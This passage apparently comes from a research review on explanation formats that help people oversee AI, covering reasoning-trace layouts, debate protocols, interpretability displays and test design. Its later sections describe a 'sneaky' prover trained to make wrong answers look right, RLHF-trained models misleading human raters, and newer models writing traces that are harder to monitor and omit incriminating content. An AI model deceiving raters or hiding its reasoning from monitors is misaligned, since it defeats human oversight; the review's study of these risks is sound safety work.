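Only the group with AI-written explanations was more accurate than the AI, which was right 60 percent of the time. This group was also more accurate than each of the other groups, by a statistically significant margin. It is less clear whether they corrected more errors, because the paper prints the same test result for accuracy and error correction, and one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

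On the visual puzzles, students scored 24.6 percent alone and between 53.5 and 60.5 percent with the AI's answer, depending on what accompanied it. Those shown probabilities scored highest, but none of the differences between kinds of help was significant. Students shown probabilities corrected 37.5 percent of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2 percent for those shown written explanations, and the overall difference between groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

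The paper also reports 69.5 percent accuracy for a policy of deferring to people when the AI is unsure. The policy takes the AI's answer if its most likely option leads the next by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. Cohen and colleagues calculated this figure from the answers of the 20 people who saw probabilities, without having anyone work under the policy. The figure is a good reason to test the policy in an experiment, but it doesn't show how people would behave under it.

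In another experiment, 27 students received the AI's help in stages. Their accuracy on visual puzzles rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8 percent) when they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

Words may suit verbal problems better than visual ones, because a reader has to translate a sentence about shapes back into the picture. But the explanations also differed, because Cohen and colleagues prompted one model for a sentence or two about each of the four LSAT options and a different model for three or four lines about the answer it chose for each puzzle. The LSAT readers may have benefited from reading about the alternatives, as people did with evaluative AI in Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment. The probabilities weren't equivalent either, since ChatGPT-5 often gave very high ones to wrong answers.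 Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate these causes.

A difference between verbal and visual tasks would help explain why the doctors in Kayser and colleagues' study did worse with text than with heatmaps when the AI misread an X-ray. It does not explain why Fernandes and colleagues found no benefit from summaries of GPT-5's reasoning. They also used LSAT-style problems, and their AI was right about as often.

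### Readiness to object

Some formats mostly change how willing people are to reject an answer (response bias) and barely change how well they tell faulty answers from correct ones (sensitivity). Two experiments can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same format if they use different shares of faulty answers.

The acceptance rates in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* show how this could happen. Readers of full traces and readers of two-sided explanations were almost equally accurate, but the second group rejected more answers of both kinds. If they had behaved the same way with other shares of wrong answers, their accuracy would have been:

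| Share of answers that are wrong | Full trace | Two-sided explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 66% |
| 50% | 60.5% | 60.4% |
| 90% | 49% | 55% |

An experimenter who used mostly right answers would recommend the trace, and one who used mostly wrong answers would recommend the two-sided explanation. Error rates vary this much among the experiments in the opening table. The AI was wrong on 22 percent of the claims in Si and colleagues' experiment, while 90 percent of the explanations in Zhou and colleagues' experiment were faulty.

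Neither the two-sided explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment nor the longer explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' clearly changed sensitivity, so bias explains their effects well.

A greater tendency to reject answers can't explain why Zhou and colleagues' students were better at locating errors with the graph. It also can't explain why running values helped in Wang and colleagues' experiment, because rejecting more of the fixes would not have helped anyone pick the one that worked.

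### Rearranging steps or adding to them

Researchers use "structure" for changes that have little in common. Zhou and colleagues' graph rearranges the steps of a solution so that related quantities are near each other. A plan adds new statements before the solution, and a reusable template adds a general formula. Readers have to check these additions too.

The results of Zhou and colleagues and Lim and colleagues conflict less than they appear to, because the two experiments compared different formats. Zhou and colleagues did not test a plan and Lim and colleagues did not test a graph, so a graph could be better than plain steps and plain steps better than a plan. The length of the reasoning probably doesn't explain the difference, because both experiments used short solutions. Lim and colleagues' traces averaged 3.8 steps, and Zhou and colleagues' had between four and seven.

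Even the plain text differed between the two experiments. Zhou and colleagues presented it as paragraphs, and students typed the faulty step into a box. Lim and colleagues divided it into separate steps, and readers picked a step from a list. In that respect, Lim and colleagues' plain text was more like Zhou and colleagues' interactive text. Zhou and colleagues' students named the faulty step 79 percent of the time with the interactive text and 66 percent of the time with the paragraphs. Lim and colleagues' readers also saw each problem six times, which may have raised their scores further.

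Adding to an explanation can help people catch errors. The descriptions that Zhang and colleagues added to each block of a database query, for example, gave students something independent to compare the code with. A plan is less useful as a check if the model makes a mistake in it and then follows it correctly.

The distinction between moving steps and adding them does not explain some of the results. Siu and colleagues' trees rearranged a rule without adding to it, much as the graph rearranged arithmetic, but made no detectable difference. Alrabbaa and colleagues also found no clear benefit from drawing proofs as trees. Rearranging helps if it removes work the reader would otherwise have to do, and most of that work remained in Siu and colleagues' experiment.

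### When people prefer the wrong format

In several experiments, people liked a format that did not help them. Siu and colleagues' participants tended to prefer rules in English but judged them no more accurately than rules in other formats. Kayser and colleagues' participants ranked text explanations first, although text made them more likely to accept bad advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people performed best with the interfaces they liked and trusted least. These interfaces made people think harder, for example by delaying the AI's explanation.

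In Lim and colleagues' experiment, the layout people preferred depended on the question. The plan was only narrowly the overall favourite, and 21 of 50 people said plain steps made it clearest how the problem was solved, compared with 11 for the plan. Plain steps also got the most votes for detecting errors, while the plan did far better on confidence. People seem to have had a fair idea of which layout helped them find mistakes, but a different layout reassured them.

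Elsewhere, preference and performance largely agreed. In Zhou and colleagues' study, students were most satisfied with the graph and also performed best with it, while plain text did poorly on both measures.

Cohen and colleagues found that ratings matched accuracy on the LSAT questions, where people rated the AI-written explanations highest for understanding, clarity and trust and were also most accurate with them. On the visual puzzles, people rated the clarity of probabilities at 4.42 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for written explanations and 3.43 for heatmaps, but were not significantly more accurate with probabilities.

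The mazes test preference more strictly, because people had to give up money to get an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues offered people 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or a smaller reward for solving it with the suggestion and a path. They adjusted the smaller reward until people were about equally willing to take either offer. People gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for a path described in words, and the highlighted path was also the one that reduced overreliance.

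The results may be mixed because people prefer formats that feel easy. This preference helps them when a format makes checking easier, as the highlighted path did, but it can mislead them when the format only makes an explanation easier to read or believe. Feedback may also matter. Participants in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study learned during training whether each of their answers was right, so they could find out which kind of path helped. An overseer who never hears about missed errors can't learn this way.

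## Designing explanations that overseers can check

The experiments settle only a few of the choices involved in designing a display for overseers. In the table below, "tested on people" means an experiment varied the choice itself and measured people's judgements. "Extrapolated" means the support comes from a related feature or task, or from AI judges. "Untested" means no study appears to have compared the alternatives.

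| Output | Design choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Cut repetition but keep every step | Extrapolated |
| Reasoning trace | Number the steps and show them in order | Tested on people, for short problems |
| Reasoning trace | Show source facts beside each step | Extrapolated |
| Reasoning trace | Hide the answer until the reader has judged the steps | Untested |
| Debate | Check quotations and show the text around them | Extrapolated |
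| Debate | Limit the length of each turn | Tested on people, little effect on accuracy |
| Debate | Let the judge ask questions | Tested on people, no effect on accuracy |
| Interpretability output | Show counterexamples beside each label | Untested |
| Interpretability output | Give predictions that the overseer can test | Extrapolated |

### Reasoning traces

Readers often fail to notice missing steps, so a designer should shorten a trace by cutting repetition, not steps. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) offers some support for this from AI models. The study gave weak models the beginning of a stronger model's trace and measured how often they then reached the right answer. Of the 12 stronger models, the three with the longest traces helped the weak models most. The four with the shortest traces ranked 7th, 8th, 11th and 12th,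 perhaps because they left out steps that the weak models needed. Unlike AI models, people tire, so a very long trace could still be worse for them. A shortened trace should also link to the full one, in case the cuts removed the mistake.

Numbered steps are a reasonable default for short problems. Lim and colleagues found that readers located errors better in plain steps than in layouts with a plan or a template. Zhou and colleagues got their best results with a graph, but *Graphionale* (2026), which compared graphs with text, suggests that graphs don't suit every reader or task. On verbal problems, graphs reduced misplaced trust in the AI only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. On visual problems, graphs made trust less accurate whether or not people enjoyed such thinking. Making graphs optional may not help much, because the people who benefited from them on verbal problems rated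 them less helpful and less satisfying than text.

Source facts could appear under each step. For the museum calculation, the display might look like this:

```
Step 3        Three children pay 3 × 8 = 24 euros.
Uses          Adult ticket: 8 euros (problem)
Other facts   Child's ticket: half price (problem), 4 euros (step 2)
              Voucher: 5 euros (problem)
```

The "other facts" matter because Nguyen and colleagues' highlights drew readers to the evidence the model had used and away from what it had left out. Software should copy the facts directly from the problem or document, since a model that misreads a problem may repeat the mistake in its summary. Zhou and colleagues' interactive formats included a list of facts, but also several other aids. Participants in *CRiDiT* (2026), a study of trust in AI, often said they considered source grounding, but this does not show that it helped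 them catch errors.

Hiding the answer might make people judge the steps on their merits. *LLM4Trust* (2026) hid it from 20 people to encourage careful reading, but did not compare this with showing it. The best evidence comes from AI monitors. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave eight monitors reasoning traces with or without a trusted reference answer. With the reference answer, the monitors caught 30 percentage points more of the faulty traces that ended in a wrong answer, but they did not improve on traces that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

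The researchers also gave monitors a false reference answer that contradicted a sound trace. The false-alarm rate rose by 58 points, and in 83 percent of the new false alarms the monitors flagged a step in the middle of the trace. The false answer apparently led them to find fault with sound steps. People might also reject a sound step when they disbelieve the answer, or overlook a bad step when they believe it. The effect could be weaker for overseers because they usually see the model's own answer, not a trusted one. A display could have readers judge the steps before seeing the answer, then let them revise their judgment.

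### Debates

An exact-match check stops a debater from inventing quotations, but not from quoting the wrong character, as happened in the debate about Paul in Tangier. Showing the sentences around each quotation and naming the speaker would make this easier to spot. All four early debate experiments gave judges genuine quotations, so they don't show how much less accurate the judges would have been without them.

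Khan and colleagues' preliminary comparison of short and long arguments suggests that a length limit mainly saves the judge time. A limit of 100 to 150 words per turn is reasonable for questions about a story, but a dispute about a large program may need more. Designers should leave room for at least one rebuttal, because some judges in Michael and colleagues' study made wrong decisions before hearing one.

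Letting the judge ask questions did not improve accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates. Questions may still be worth allowing when the judge doesn't understand a term, but a protocol should not depend on them to uncover missing evidence, because consultancy judges could also ask questions and often failed to get the key evidence. A designer could instead require each debater to respond to the opponent's strongest quotation, although this is also untested.

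### Interpretability outputs

Labels for a model's features usually come with examples that fit them. A display could also search for examples that don't. For the DECODE feature that responds to words such as "station", it might show:

```
Label                          Words beginning with "sta"
Fits the label, active         station, static, Stanford
Fits the label, not active     state
```

The last line shows the exception. The display should also search for the opposite kind of counterexample, text that activates the feature but doesn't fit the label. It should use several collections of text, because the "songs" label for BERT's neuron 221 fitted only the Quora questions.

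A prediction gives the overseer something to check besides the label's wording. If a model reaches "Austin" by way of "Texas", then replacing Dallas with Oakland in the prompt should change its answer to Sacramento, and weakening the "Texas" feature should make "Austin" less likely. The overseer should write down the expected result before running the test, because almost any result can be made to fit an explanation afterwards. Participants in the study by Labarta and colleagues used a tool that allowed such experiments, but nobody attempted the tasks without it for comparison.

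*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) suggests that the question overseers are asked also matters. It examined AI explanations of why requests were denied. When a request fails for two reasons, an explanation can correctly name one of them and still mislead, because fixing only that one won't get the request approved. Three AI judges rated whether the reasons given were true and whether changing the facts named would get the request approved. Each rating was scored on how well it separated explanations that would work from those that wouldn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ratings of truth scored only 0.56 to 0.62, while ratings of whether the change would work scored 0.97 and 0.92 for two judges and 0.67 for the third. The second question had an advantage because it asked directly about the outcome being measured, but that is also the reason to ask overseers about consequences when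 those are what matter.

### Training a model to be checkable

A developer can also train the model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family and school arithmetic problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each was to be correct. In its "helpful" role, the prover had to give right answers, and in its "sneaky" role, it had to give wrong answers that looked right.

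Each round of training had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned to get high scores from the verifier. In the helpful role it earned a reward for convincing solutions with right answers, and in the sneaky role for convincing solutions with wrong answers.

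The sneaky prover's new misleading solutions then became training data for the next verifier. The prover's early mistakes were often obvious, but later ones were subtler. In one solution, two people need paint for 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The prover correctly sets up 1,150 ÷ 400 but gives the result as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they buy four gallons instead of three.

To test whether the training also helped people, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. They collected 15,983 judgements, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. When the researchers trained the prover only to get right answers, people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions, which eventually became largely unintelligible. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, it solved many more problems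 than the original model, and its solutions were about as easy to judge.

The prover trained to write legible solutions solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for right answers, about 60 percent compared with 80 percent. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. They also report that people found the sneaky prover's later solutions harder to judge. But this was a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the result.

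The method depends on the verifier learning to recognise errors and not just the sneaky prover's style. In early rounds, even a tiny classifier could tell almost perfectly which role had written a solution. The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked with a verifier that had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but failed with one as large as the prover and with one ten times smaller than the verifier that worked.

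Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver finds the answer, and a translator rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check, keeping the same answer. The translated solutions were right 56.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.0 percent for the solver's original solutions and 22.3 percent for a single prover trained in the older way. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people.

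A translation can also hide an error by repairing or omitting a faulty step while keeping the wrong answer. Kim and Lee knew the right answers, so in training they could penalise translations that made the solver's wrong answers convincing. An overseer doesn't know the right answers, so the display should show the original solution beside the translation.

### Training on human approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches them to produce outputs that people are likely to rate highly. The risk is that a model can earn better ratings by becoming harder to fault rather than more correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with programming problems and questions about long passages. People had ten minutes to judge a program or three minutes to judge an answer.

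After the training, the share of wrong outputs that people approved rose by about 18 to 24 percentage points, although the models had barely improved at the tasks. The arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often, which removed a cue that readers in other experiments had used to catch errors. Wrong programs became harder to read but still passed the tests people wrote for them.

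Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The original code gave the model such short extracts of the passages that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model, which stood in for human raters during training, received no passage, so it could not reward answers for being true, and persuasive arguments were an easy way to get a high score. Chandna and colleagues restored the passages, switched to a newer model and made some other changes. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy.

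They attribute the original problem entirely to the missing text. But the problem also disappeared when they removed the text again and kept the newer model, so something else they had changed must have contributed. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. Wen replied that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either, but those judges had access to verified quotations and other help that the reward model lacked.

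People approved more wrong outputs from the models that Wen and colleagues trained. It is less certain how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, since the raters may have more information than this reward model did. For a new explanation format, it is safer to reward answers that developers know are right, as Kirchner and colleagues did, than to reward approval alone.

### Keeping traces readable

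A display can't help much if the trace itself becomes unreadable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes two scores from 0 to 4, both assigned by an AI model. Legibility measures whether a person can follow the text, and coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the model's answer. The legibility score fell when the researchers encoded traces or replaced words with nonsense, and the coverage score fell when they removed an important step.

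Five models from 2025 averaged between 95 and 99.9 percent of the maximum on both scores. These figures cover only hard problems that the models had solved correctly. Neither score measures whether the reasoning is sound, so a trace can get full marks and still contain a wrong step. The scores are useful for noticing that traces are getting worse, but they can't replace a test of whether people catch errors.

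More recent models give some reason for concern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra has more control over what it writes in them and is less likely to include incriminating information. According to Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models but still considered its traces legible. In one incident report, OpenAI printed plain-language versions of its agents' reasoning beside the originals, presumably because the originals were hard to read.

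Davies and Bearman want developers to publish legibility scores regularly, along with tests of faithfulness and of how much the traces help monitors catch harmful behaviour. These three properties need separate measurements. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study in which a monitor of reasoning about security flaws did no better than always giving the most common verdict, even with access to the reference answer.

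### A test for a new format

A company testing whether a new graph display helps overseers catch errors should compare three groups: one with the graph and its interface aids, one with plain text and the same aids, and one with plain text alone. The difference between the first two groups shows the effect of the graph, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of the aids. All three should see the same reasoning, and someone should check by hand that converting it to each format hasn't added or removed mistakes.

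Half the faulty explanations should contain injected errors and half natural ones, with separate results for each. Before the test, experts should agree on where each natural error begins. People should say whether each explanation is sound and, if not, name the faulty step. The localisation score should include every faulty explanation, even those whose errors people missed. If the same mistake appears in both the plan and the solution, either location should count as correct.

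Most of the test should use equal numbers of faulty and sound explanations, because this gives good estimates of both hits and false alarms, and therefore of d′. The number of people needed depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60 to 70 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each format needs this many judgements of faulty explanations:

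n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

This assumes that every judgement is independent, but some people catch more errors than others. If each person judges ten faulty explanations and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. Each format then needs about 670 judgements of faulty explanations from 67 people, more than twice as many people as Zhou and colleagues had. Everyone would also judge ten sound explanations, so the three groups would need about 200 people and 4,000 judgements in total.

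A test of that size could still miss an improvement in sensitivity (d′), because uncertainty in the false-alarm rate adds to the uncertainty in d′. If the false-alarm rate is 20 percent with both formats, a rise in hits from 60 to 70 percent raises d′ from about 1.09 to 1.37. Under the same assumptions, detecting that increase in d′ takes about 150 people per format, or fewer if the people who flag more faulty explanations also flag more sound ones.

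The company also needs to test many different explanations. If 67 people all judge the same ten faulty ones, the test shows only which format works better for those ten. Drawing each person's ten from a pool of 50 or more would help, and the analysis should account for differences between explanations as well as between people.

The test needs many more judgements when the share of errors is realistic. If 5 percent of explanations are faulty, a person who reads 40 sees only two faulty ones. Detecting the same rise in hits would take about 390 judgements of faulty explanations per format. That requires 194 people and almost 7,800 judgements in total per format, or about 23,300 judgements across all three groups. It would take fewer judgements to run the balanced test first and then repeat it at the realistic rate, comparing only the best format with plain text that has the same aids.

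If the company later trains its model on ratings from people who use the new display, it should repeat the test with errors the trained model makes on its own, because the errors that remain may be the ones that readers of that display tend to miss.
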